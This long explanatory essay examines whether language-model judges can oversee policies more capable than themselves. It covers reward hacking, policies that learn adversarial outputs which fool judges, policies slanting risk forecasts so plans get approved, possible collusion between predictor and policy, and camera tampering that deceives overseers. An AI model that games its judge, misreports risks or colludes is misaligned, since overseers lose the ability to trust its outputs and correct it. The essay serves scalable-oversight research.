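# Whether language-model judges stay adequate once policies exceed them in capability

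## What a language-model judge does, and what it means for a policy to exceed it

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that scores, compares or approves another model's output. Developers turned to judges because much of what they want from a model has no answer key. A short program can check a sum but not whether a medical explanation leaves out something the patient needed to hear, and the people who can check that are slow and expensive. Runyang You, Hongru Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic form of judging as a function, ŷ = J(x, C). The judge J takes the output being evaluated, x, and any context C the developer supplies (a marking scheme, a reference answer, a few examples), and returns a verdict ŷ, which may be a score, a preference between two candidates or a critique.

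Researchers call the model being judged the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system adjusts itself to earn higher scores. If the judge's verdicts serve as those scores and the policy becomes more capable than the judge, the weaker model's scores determine what counts as good work by the stronger one. This problem is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems that can do more than their supervisors.

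### How a verdict becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on medical and science questions with a loop that is now common. It starts from a prompt, say a clinical question. A strong model has already written a rubric for that prompt, working from a reference answer: 7 to 20 criteria, each with the label essential, important, optional or pitfall. The policy, a seven-billion-parameter open model named Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 different responses to the prompt. The judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, then reads each response against the rubric. In one version it decides criterion by criterion, and a weighted average turns its decisions into a number between 0 and 1:

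r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the response meets a criterion and 0 if it does not. The criterion's weight, w, is 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if it is important, 0.3 if it is optional and 0.9 if it is about avoiding a pitfall. With one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the important one earns 2.2 out of 2.9, or about 0.76. In the version that worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled.

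In the last step, an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each of the 16 scores with their average and adjusts the policy's parameters to make above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. The loop then moves to the next prompt. The policy receives only the prompt, so the rubric influences it only through these scores.

Training on a model's verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the judge can either label pairs of responses in advance to train a separate reward model that does the scoring, or supply the reward directly while the policy trains. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used the direct method on mathematics problems. They asked the judge for eight independent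 votes on each solution and used the average as the reward, so a solution that won six votes earned 0.75.

In every version, the reward records whether the judge accepted the output, and the judge can be wrong. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from a policy in training. A word problem asks how many pictures three children drew. The policy correctly works out 5, 8 and 28, but adds them to get 31 instead of 41. The judge, which has no reference answer, scores the solution at 0.82 and accepts it. A wrong or harmful output that the judge accepts is a false positive, and the training update makes outputs like it more likely. Reward hacking is training that raises the judge's score without the improvement the score was meant to track.

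### Values from a judge instead of a formula

RLAIF began as a way to give a model values. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why. The standard method at the time needed tens of thousands of human preference labels, too many for anyone to read through and summarize. The group replaced the human labels about harm with a short list of written principles.

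Their training had two stages. In the first, a model answered a harmful request, criticized its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it; the researchers then trained a model on the rewrites. In the second, that model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model received both as a multiple-choice question, along with one of 16 principles. One principle asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." The probabilities the feedback model gave options A and B became the label. The researchers trained the reward model on about 183,000 of these labels and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness.

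Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant less harmful than ones trained on human labels, though they were instructed to prefer refusals that gave an explanation over evasive ones. The method also produced an early example of reward hacking. Models trained for too long added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts.

Nobody had to define "wise" or "polite" for this procedure, because the feedback model interprets the words in a principle using what it learned from human writing. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how far this could go and found that one general principle could partly replace a long list, though specific principles still added some value. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list with a long document that explains the reasons behind the values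 it wants its model Claude to have. Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, so a language model still acts as a judge.

### The hope and the worry

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) gives the plainest statement of the hope behind all this. Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, had long argued that human values were too complex to write down as a function that a machine could safely maximize. Barnett answered that GPT-4 already came close to being such a function, since one could describe an outcome, ask whether it was good or bad, and get a reply about as reliable as an ordinary person's. The institute's researchers replied that they had never doubted an AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was making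 it care about them. Barnett granted that this second problem remained, but he drew the distinction that is relevant to judging. He argued that a system that openly reports its valuations offers more than one that only has the knowledge internally, since the latter might lie or stay silent.

Later evidence supports the claim about knowledge. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church, which Americans had rated for appropriateness on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5 predicted the average ratings better than any of the 555 participants' own ratings. Three later models beat between 96.0% and 98.7% of the participants. The comparison slightly favors the models, because they were asked to estimate the average while the participants were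 asked only for their own views. The models are still a very good source of ordinary norms, but they shared many of their errors, so one model is a poor check on another.

In these scenarios, though, the description contains everything a rater needs. Barnett's function likewise takes an outcome as its input. A policy instead produces a code patch, a treatment plan or a series of commands, and the judge has to work out what the outcome will be. Suppose a policy that maintains a hospital's ordering software proposes to merge two tables of drug names. The judge would reject a wrong dose if someone described one to it, but it will approve the merge if it cannot work out that the change will let staff confuse two similar drugs.

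Bai and colleagues named both requirements in 2022, writing that supervision by AI might keep up with powerful systems if the supervisor's capability grows in proportion to the actor's and the supervisor stays aligned with the intended goals. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes the same pair in its principle of informed oversight, which holds that misalignment is ruled out if the overseer knows everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and always endorses outputs correctly. According to the paper, a superhuman system will choose actions for reasons that its overseers would not understand by default. Knowledge of human norms helps an overseer endorse outputs correctly but does little to help it find out what the AI "knew".

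### What it means to exceed a judge

A policy may solve more tasks than its judge, have more factual knowledge, or predict more of an action's consequences. These advantages often occur together in a stronger model, but they lead the judge to make different mistakes.

A knowledge gap matters when a verdict depends on a fact the judge lacks, such as whether a dosage matches current prescribing information. The judge then relies on what it already believes and, as You et al. point out, may mark down a valid approach just because it is unfamiliar. A knowledge gap can therefore cause unfair rejections as well as false positives. The judge can often close the gap by looking the fact up. A gap in foresight is harder to close this way because, at the time of the verdict, nobody has yet recorded what the action did.

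Task-solving is the easiest to measure, and most experiments measure it or a proxy for it. The crudest proxy is model size. Wang uses a finer one, logit(AUC) − logit(accuracy), where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). AUC is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, and accuracy is the share of problems that the policy solves. A larger value means the judge is further ahead of the policy. A judge can be ahead on average and still get individual verdicts wrong. The judge that wrongly accepted 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28 was nearly five times the policy's size and ahead by 1.49 on this measure, with an AUC of 0.873 against the policy's accuracy of 0.61.

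Wang's measure compares the judge's skill at *grading* with the policy's skill at *solving*, and a model's skill at one can differ from its skill at the other. The clearest example is the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own, but a policy whose only reward for correctness was that judge's verdict reached 72.6%. The policy reached 74.7% with debate, in which a second copy of the policy criticizes the solution before the judge votes, and 77.3% when trained on the true answers instead.

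A policy that solves a problem on some attempts and fails on others can improve as long as the judge tends to favour the correct attempts. The judge never has to solve the problem on its own. The policy here also came from a stronger class of model and had ability that training could bring out. When a strong model improves past the weaker model that supplies its labels, this is called weak-to-strong generalization. Accuracy peaked at 72.6%, however, and declined with further training. The researchers could locate the peak only because they had the ground truth, the correct answers that they kept from the judge.

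A judge can also misgrade problems that it could solve if asked separately. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found GPT-4 doing this with elementary mathematics, because the answers it was grading misled it. In a small test of ten problems, each shown with the answers in both orders, it passed a wrong answer 14 times out of 20. With a reference solution, it did so 3 times.

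### Ranking, rewarding and approving

How accurate a judge must be depends on how its verdicts are used. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge for ranking chatbots, and it agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Because a ranking averages over many verdicts, scattered mistakes mostly cancel, though a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, does not. A judge can therefore be wrong about many individual answers and still put the models in the right order.

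Giving rewards requires finer distinctions, between answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), scores from GPT-5-mini, a cheap judge, correlated at 0.84 with those of the stronger GPT-5.2 over all answers, but at only 0.54 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the best answer by GPT-5-mini's scores captured 52% of the available gain, and using GPT-4.1-nano, a still cheaper judge, captured 2%. These figures measure agreement with a stronger model, not correctness, but they bear directly on training because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score, so a judge's ability to tell that one prompt drew better answers than another doesn't help.

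Training also changes which mistakes the judge encounters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked GPT-4o-mini against the majority vote of three frontier models, using responses from a policy that had not yet trained against GPT-4o-mini. It wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts. A leaderboard might still be usable with those error rates. But training makes each wrongly credited response that beats its group's average more probable, so the error rate measured beforehand stops describing the outputs the judge receives.

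A policy that learns to exploit a judge during training can also mislead the judges used to evaluate it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges that reason before deciding learned to produce adversarial outputs that also scored well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark graded by a language model. A good score from one judge is therefore weak evidence that training against another judge went well.

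Approving a single action is the most demanding use of a judge. For example, an agent asks to delete a set of old backups, and the judge allows or blocks the deletion. A mistake can't be averaged out across many judgments, and there is often no rival proposal to compare, so the judge has to decide whether the action is acceptable in itself. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance here, because if almost all proposals are harmless, a judge that approves everything will be right almost every time. A better measure weighs the number of rare harmful proposals the judge approves, and the damage each one does, against the useful work it blocks.

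### Why judges end up weaker than policies

As of late 2026, developers use language-model judges to compare models, to reward them in training and to filter the synthetic text they train on. Many of these judges are weaker than the best model available, and Mahmoud and colleagues name expense as one reason weak judges remain a common choice. In training, a judge that scores 16 responses to a prompt on up to 20 criteria each, one criterion at a time, returns as many as 320 verdicts before the policy learns from that prompt.

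Cheap judges are also sometimes good enough to use. In *Autorubric* (2026), judging 50 training steps on a few hundred prompts with a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Flash cost about $12. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a simple classifier, trained on GPT-4o's labels, to read verdicts from the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Rewards from this judge raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. With an eight-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the policy reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long. In that comparison, how the verdict was extracted mattered more than the judge's size.

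Other gaps come from the order in which developers build models. While a new model is in training, the strongest finished model available may well be its predecessor, and Kenton and colleagues consider it natural for AI development to proceed with the previous generation as judge. A gap can also open during training. In their experiment, the judge stayed frozen while the policy learned. The policy initially solved slightly fewer problems than the judge, but it solved more after a small amount of training.

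## Splitting a judgment into predicting consequences and scoring outcomes

A judge that approves the merger of the hospital's drug tables may have failed to foresee that staff would confuse the drugs, or it may have foreseen the confusion and given it too little weight. Better forecasts would fix the first mistake and better values would fix the second, but a single rating from 1 to 10 doesn't show which one the judge made. Decision theory treats forecasts and values separately. It scores an action by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

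### How a forecasting error becomes a wrong verdict

Let p(o) be the probability that an action leads to outcome o, and v(o) the value of that outcome. The true score of the action is

V = Σ p(o) · v(o)

where Σ means adding up over all possible outcomes. Estimating p(o) is consequence prediction, and estimating v(o) is outcome scoring. The judge has only its estimates, p̂(o) and v̂(o), so it arrives at V̂ = Σ p̂(o) · v̂(o). To find the source of its error, add and subtract Σ p̂(o) · v(o), the score that a judge with the same forecasts and perfect values would give:

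V̂ − V = Σ (p̂(o) − p(o)) · v(o) + Σ p̂(o) · (v̂(o) − v(o))

The first sum is the forecasting error and the second is the valuation error. If the judge's values are perfect, the second sum is zero, but the first can still be very large because each error in probability is multiplied by what is at stake. The second sum weights every value by the judge's forecast, so if the judge assigns zero probability to an outcome, such as a catastrophe, the value it places on that outcome doesn't affect the score, even if that value is exactly right.

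Suppose Plan A gains 10 points unless it ends in a disaster worth −1000 points, which has a 2% chance of happening. Plan B gains 5 points for certain. The true expected score of A is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1000 = −10.2, so B is better. If a judge scores each outcome correctly but puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, it scores A at 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1000 = 8.99 and picks it. The whole error of 19.19 points comes from underestimating the chance of disaster.

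If the judge estimates the risk at q, it scores A at 10 − 1010q, which is more than 5 when q is below about 0.5%. The judge chooses wrongly only when its estimate is below that threshold. An estimate of 10% would be five times too high but would still lead to the right choice.

The arithmetic alone doesn't show that forecasting is the weaker part. With a correct forecast of 2%, the judge would still choose A if it valued the disaster at anything milder than −240. An error of roughly a factor of four in either the forecast or the value is therefore enough to change the choice, and smaller errors in both can combine to do the same. A judge that put the risk at 0.9% and the disaster at −500 would score A at 5.41 and choose it, although neither error alone would have changed its choice.

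Models already predict ordinary social norms very well, which is the reason to suspect a judge's forecasts of consequences rather than its scoring of outcomes. But a model that rates everyday behaviour accurately on a scale from 0 to 9 may still be unable to tell an outcome worth −1000 from one worth −240.

### Proposals that divide the work

The economist Robin Hanson proposed this split for governments. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) describes a system called futarchy, in which voters say what they want and their elected representatives oversee the measurement of national welfare. Speculators bet on how high that measure will be if a proposed policy passes, and the government adopts the policy if the market prices imply that it would raise welfare. The speculators thus predict the policy's consequences, which the welfare measure is used to score. In an interview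 on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson said that democracy aggregates both values and information but does a poor job with information, and that he wanted to replace that part and "leave the value part alone."

Under futarchy, traders lose money on bad forecasts, which is possible only because officials later measure the outcome the traders bet on. Like any judge of actions, futarchy can also confuse correlation with causation. A bet that pays out only if a policy passes shows what tends to happen when the policy passes, which may differ from what the policy causes. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of an election that the Democrats win because the economy is already bad. A forecaster could correctly expect a weak economy after a Democratic victory even if voting for Democrats did the economy no harm. The p(o) in the formula must therefore reflect what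 an action would cause, not just what tends to accompany it. For example, engineers usually restart a server when it is already failing, so a judge that learned from their records might conclude that restarts cause outages.

Some people also object to certain actions regardless of the consequences. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* allows for this by letting "outcomes" include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. The formula still applies, but someone now has to decide whether a given action counts as, say, a betrayal, which is partly a value judgment. The economist Tyler Cowen objected to futarchy, arguing that values and beliefs don't separate so easily. Words like "cruel" illustrate the difficulty because they both describe and condemn.

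*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes an early machine-learning version of the split, in which a learned model predicts consequences and a user scores them. The aim was for an agent to learn what its user considers unsafe without first having to do it. A dynamics model learns, usually from random behaviour, how an environment responds to actions. The system uses this model to generate hypothetical sequences of behaviour, and the user labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns to predict these labels, and the agent plans using both models.

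The system selected hypothetical behaviour to show the user if several copies of the reward model disagreed about it, if it was unlike anything already labelled, or if its predicted reward was very high or very low. The high-reward examples exposed reward hacking before deployment. In a navigation task, the early reward model had wrongly generalized that continuing past the goal was good, and the user's labels corrected it. The finished agent never entered the trap in that task, while agents trained by two comparison methods failed 75% of the time.

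However, prediction was easy in this experiment because the researchers wrote the navigation task's dynamics by hand, and their "users" were programs that could read the true reward. The researchers noted that a real user may be unable to evaluate behaviour in long tasks, such as managing public transit or giving a sequence of drug treatments. A forecast that stops too early leaves some of the prediction to the person scoring it. For example, someone who sees a month of predicted doses still has to work out what those doses will do to the patient.

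*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this division to support a mathematical guarantee. A world model predicts how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, in the terms that a safety specification uses to define which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against both and produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of a violation. Unlike the scores in the two-plan example, a specification usually sets a pass-or-fail threshold. It might forbid any plan with more than a 0.1% chance of disaster, and would then reject Plan A without weighing 10 points against 5.

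Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 and specifications from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A language-model judge with written principles comes near the bottom of both scales. Its specification is at level 2 because a black-box model interprets it, and its world model is at level 0 because its assumptions about the world mostly remain implicit in its training.

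Any guarantee of this kind is only as reliable as the world model. In a simple case they work through, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and the plan has a thousand steps, this lower bound is only about 37%. Yu (2026) adds in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, since errors also enter through observations, memory, evaluation and the execution of the plan.

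One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate world models are possible. That is reasonable for their purposes, but it doesn't help a weaker judge much, because the accurate model might exist only inside the policy. They also concede that it is hard to keep prediction out of the specification. Whether a piece of advice is "harmful" depends on many facts about the world, so a robust definition of harm needs its own detailed world model.

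In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that is not an agent, which they call Scientist AI. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates a safety specification under each plausible reading of that specification. It would block the action if any of these probabilities exceeded a threshold. This design separates Scientist AI's predictions from the specification used to score them.

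Considering every plausible reading is a cautious way to handle uncertainty about values, but it doesn't protect against a bad forecast. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail would block Plan A if it estimated the risk correctly, but allow it if it estimated the risk at 0.1%. The paper mentions that aviation keeps the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion flight hours, and acknowledges that nobody can yet quantify AI's risks with anything like that precision.

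### Who should make the forecast

The simplest arrangement leaves forecasting to the judge, which has no stake in the plan but may foresee less than the policy does. Asking the judge to list possible outcomes and their probabilities before scoring makes its assumptions visible, but doesn't add any outcomes it didn't predict.

The policy may be able to give a better forecast, since it wrote the plan and may have considered consequences that the judge would miss. But if the policy gets a reward for approved plans, training will favour whatever forecasts get plans approved. For Plan A, that means any estimate below 0.5%. The policy also influences which outcomes the judge considers, so it can mislead the judge by leaving one out.

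A developer could respond by grading the policy's forecasts against what later happens, using a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its actual probability estimate. The most familiar is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Grading works well for common events but is slow for rare ones. If a policy carries out 50 actions that each have a 2% chance of disaster, there is a 36% chance that none of them causes one. In that case, a dishonest forecast of 0.1% would score better than an honest one of 2%.

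An independent predictor avoids the conflict of interest. It could supply probabilities or, as in hindsight simulation, write out an imagined aftermath for the judge to score. But it has to forecast the consequences of this kind of action about as well as the policy can, or the gap between policy and judge reappears between policy and predictor. A strong enough predictor with goals of its own might also collude with the policy. Bengio and colleagues worry that two AI systems may cooperate at people's expense when that serves the goals of both, which is one reason they want a predictor without goals.

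### When the forecast describes the wrong thing

Even a strong predictor with no reason to slant its forecasts can mislead a judge. The nonprofit Alignment Research Center gave an example in 2021, in a problem it called *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Cameras watch a diamond in a vault, an AI operates the vault's machinery, and a prediction model forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People then choose a sequence whose predicted footage shows the diamond in its place. However, some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The model would correctly predict footage that shows the diamond in place, so people could choose one of these sequences even though it would leave the vault empty.

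The forecast may be completely accurate, but it gives the probability of each possible *video*, and the formula needs the probability of each possible *state of the vault*. The prediction model may also represent the tampering internally and use that to predict what the cameras will record. The problem is how to get this information out of the model.

One idea is to train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using correct answers that people supply for cases they understand. This training could produce a reporter that translates the prediction model's internal information about the diamond, or one that predicts what a person would conclude from watching the footage. The two give the same answers whenever people are right, which includes all the training cases if people labelled those correctly. They differ only when the footage would fool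 people, and nobody can correctly label those cases.

The hospital software example has the same structure. A policy might accurately forecast that the merged tables will pass every automated test and produce no error messages. But the tests don't measure whether the tables confuse nurses, who could still choose the wrong drug. If the judge asks the policy whether patients will come to harm, the answer might reflect what the policy has worked out or what the judge would conclude from the test results. Dalrymple and colleagues face the same problem when they consider forbidding an AI to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, since no reliable method exists for reading beliefs out of a black-box model.

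### How well models forecast ordinary events

On standard forecasting questions, the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model tested, and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

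Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute acknowledges this weakness and planned a new round for autumn 2026. However, a tournament with live human opponents produced a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points.

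A more important criticism for judging is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each question drawn from prediction markets, and these questions make up about half of the benchmark. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters reliably improved on that price after a correction for the number of tests, and that 442 scored worse than the price. Someone who copied the price would have matched or beaten almost everyone, but a judge that reads a proposed database change has no market price to copy.

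### How well models forecast rare events and the effects of actions

A judge of actions mostly faces harder questions about what would happen if someone took an action and how likely a very rare outcome is. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, the experts Alexander spoke to still expected models to trail the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

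Real events make poor tests of forecasting because each happens only once, so the outcome doesn't show how probable it was. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used simulated worlds instead in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They paused a simulation, gave 24 models a written report on its state and asked what would happen next. They then replayed the simulation from the same point, usually 1,000 times with different random numbers, and counted how often each event occurred to estimate its true probability.

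One of the simulations was a version of the city-building game SimCity, with fires, plane crashes and other disasters. For 940 rare events with an average true probability of 1.5%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. The researchers had selected these questions because the true probabilities were low, so any forecaster with incomplete information would overestimate somewhat. But eight of the 24 models failed to beat a simple baseline that used the rates of similar events in other cities.

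This is the opposite of the mistake in the two-plan example, and a judge with this bias would block a lot of useful work. If the true risk of Plan A were 0.1%, the plan would be worth 8.99, clearly better than Plan B, but a judge that put the risk at 5% would score it at −40.5 and reject it. The finding is only partly reassuring about disasters because each question named the event, whereas a judge reading a plan has to identify the possible disaster before it can overestimate its probability.

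For quantities that grow, the models erred in the other direction and forecast too low. When a forecaster gives a 75% chance that a number will stay below some level, the number should exceed that level a quarter of the time. In forecasts made 150 turns ahead in a strategy game modelled on Civilization, the actual figures exceeded the models' 75% level 55.8% of the time. In forecasts of historical US measles cases made 20 weeks ahead, they exceeded it 82.3% of the time on average across 28 models, and more than 25% of the time for every model. A judge could therefore overestimate the risk of a named accident and underestimate the risk of a problem that spreads. A second model would be unlikely to correct either bias, because all the models shared both.

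Lee and colleagues also tested whether models could account for an intervention. They described an epidemic among 5,000 simulated people and said that a quarter, half or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers forecast the resulting infections better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Without a vaccine, however, only 7 of 24 models beat a textbook epidemic equation that relied solely on the written report, so the others had enough information to do better.

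In the strategy game, the researchers revealed one true fact about the future and asked for a revised forecast. When the fact made a real difference, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move them, and on average the revised forecasts were no better than the originals. A judge with this weakness might recognize that an action raises a risk but be unable to tell whether the risk becomes high enough to matter. The researchers ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting, so the results may understate what the models can do with more reasoning.

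### Predicting which research idea will work

Predicting which research ideas will work is a test closer to judging what a policy might propose. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods for getting around a model's safety training. The task was to predict which idea had performed better on most of the benchmarks in the source paper. Because "better" is defined by the benchmark results, the task consists almost entirely of predicting consequences.

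The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding related papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it was right 77% of the time. Without the fine-tuning, it was right about 52% of the time, and o3, a stronger reasoning model also from OpenAI, did little better than chance even with the same search tool. Each model saw every pair in both orders and was counted as right only if it chose the right idea both times.

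Human experts found the task just as hard. On 45 pairs about language-model topics, the majority view of five researchers was right 48.9% of the time, and the fine-tuned system was right 64.4% of the time. The difference is only seven pairs, so the size of the system's lead is uncertain. The system also reached 63.6% accuracy on unpublished ideas that could not have appeared in its training data.

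These results qualify the claim that an independent predictor must be as strong as the policy. The predictor needs to be as good as the policy at forecasting the consequences of the kind of action in question, and a model with weaker general abilities can reach that level through specialized training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports this by showing that small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models on a similar task.

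The training worked because it used recorded results. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only the reasoning that had led to correct predictions, its accuracy was about 48%, slightly lower than without fine-tuning. AI research produces thousands of published comparisons to learn from, but hospitals have no similar record of merged drug tables and the harm that followed. Any such record would also contain fewer examples of rarer disasters.

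## Whether facts and values separate cleanly in ethical judgment

Dividing a judgment into forecasts and scores works only if one model can describe an outcome and leave the evaluation to another. Words like "cruel", "reckless" and "exploitative" make this difficult because they describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls a driver reckless is saying that the driver took a large risk and condemning the driver for it. Philosophers call the concepts these words express thick concepts, and contrast them with thin concepts, such as good, wrong and ought, which evaluate with little or no description.

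The term "thick concept" comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who described such concepts in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) as "world-guided" and "action-guiding". They are world-guided because the facts determine when they apply, so people who have learned one can often agree about a new case and can also get a case wrong. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* gives the example of infidelity, where an accuser has to correct the charge if the accused never broke an agreement. Thick concepts are action-guiding because someone usually has a reason to act when one applies, though other reasons may outweigh it.

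If every thick concept divides into a neutral description and an evaluation, a predictor can supply the description and a scorer can supply the evaluation. If a concept doesn't divide this way, the predictor must either use the thick word, and so do some of the scoring, or avoid it and risk leaving out what matters.

### The case for entanglement

Williams was arguing against R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher who thought that thick concepts can be separated into a description and an evaluation. On Hare's analysis, calling a plan exploitative means saying that it has certain features and that one ought not to do things with those features. On this view, the features alone determine which plans the word applies to, so someone could invent a neutral word for exactly the same plans.

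Williams saw no reason to think that such a word must be available. When people apply a concept to new cases, they are guided by why the concept matters to them, so an observer who ignored that interest might be unable to see what the cases have in common.

Williams was drawing on an argument that John McDowell had set out in 1981, which philosophers call the disentangling argument. Its target is non-cognitivism, the view that moral statements express attitudes instead of stating facts. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

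1. People apply at least some thick concepts correctly or incorrectly, and don't just use them to vent feelings.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, a concept that people can apply correctly must pick out some natural kind of thing, which science could identify without mentioning values.
3. An outsider could then learn to apply the concept to new cases by studying that kind of thing, without trying to understand why the community cares about it.
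4. For at least one of these concepts, no outsider could do this.

Non-cognitivism is therefore false. McDowell supports the claim about outsiders with a thought experiment in which an observer tries to predict how a community will use a virtue term without trying to understand the community's admiration for the virtue. Readers who think the observer could succeed have no reason to accept the conclusion.

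Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues that the neutral part of "cruel" cannot be "causing deep suffering", the obvious candidate. Surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthesia and were not normally cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent may also be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam adds that "deep suffering" isn't neutral either, since it means more than a lot of pain.

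The same thing happens with "exploitative". Suppose a policy advises a hospital group to buy the only other hospital in town. It forecasts that the average pay of the town's 1,000 nurses will fall by 2% because they will no longer have a second employer to turn to. A critic calls the merger exploitative. A neutral definition might be that people accept poor terms because they have no better option. This covers the nurses, but it also covers a struggling charity that pays its staff as much as it can afford. It leaves out a rich buyer who offers a desperate person a generous price for a kidney, which many people would call exploitative. Adding that the stronger party takes *unfair* advantage handles all three cases, but "unfair" is itself an evaluation.

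### How separabilists reply

Hare argued that a hard-bitten outsider who doesn't value kindness can still recognize the qualities that people call kind, and predict that they will use the word for someone with very similar qualities. Blomberg objects that this assumes the cases resemble each other in some purely descriptive way, which McDowell denied. Hare also misread the argument, since McDowell and Williams both allowed that an observer could predict a community's verdicts without *sharing* its values. They claimed only that the observer would have to make some sense of those values. Blomberg fairly complains that they never explain what making sense of them involves.

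A language model that judges the merger doesn't settle this dispute. It may well predict which plans people would call exploitative, but it learned the word from texts full of people's reasons for using it, so it differs from the uncomprehending outsider McDowell imagined. Developers can leave the question open, because both sides accept that someone who understands a community's concerns can learn to apply its thick concepts. Blomberg also cites Jonathan Dancy's argument that connectionist models, an early form of neural network, show how a learner might master a concept even if no natural feature unites its instances.

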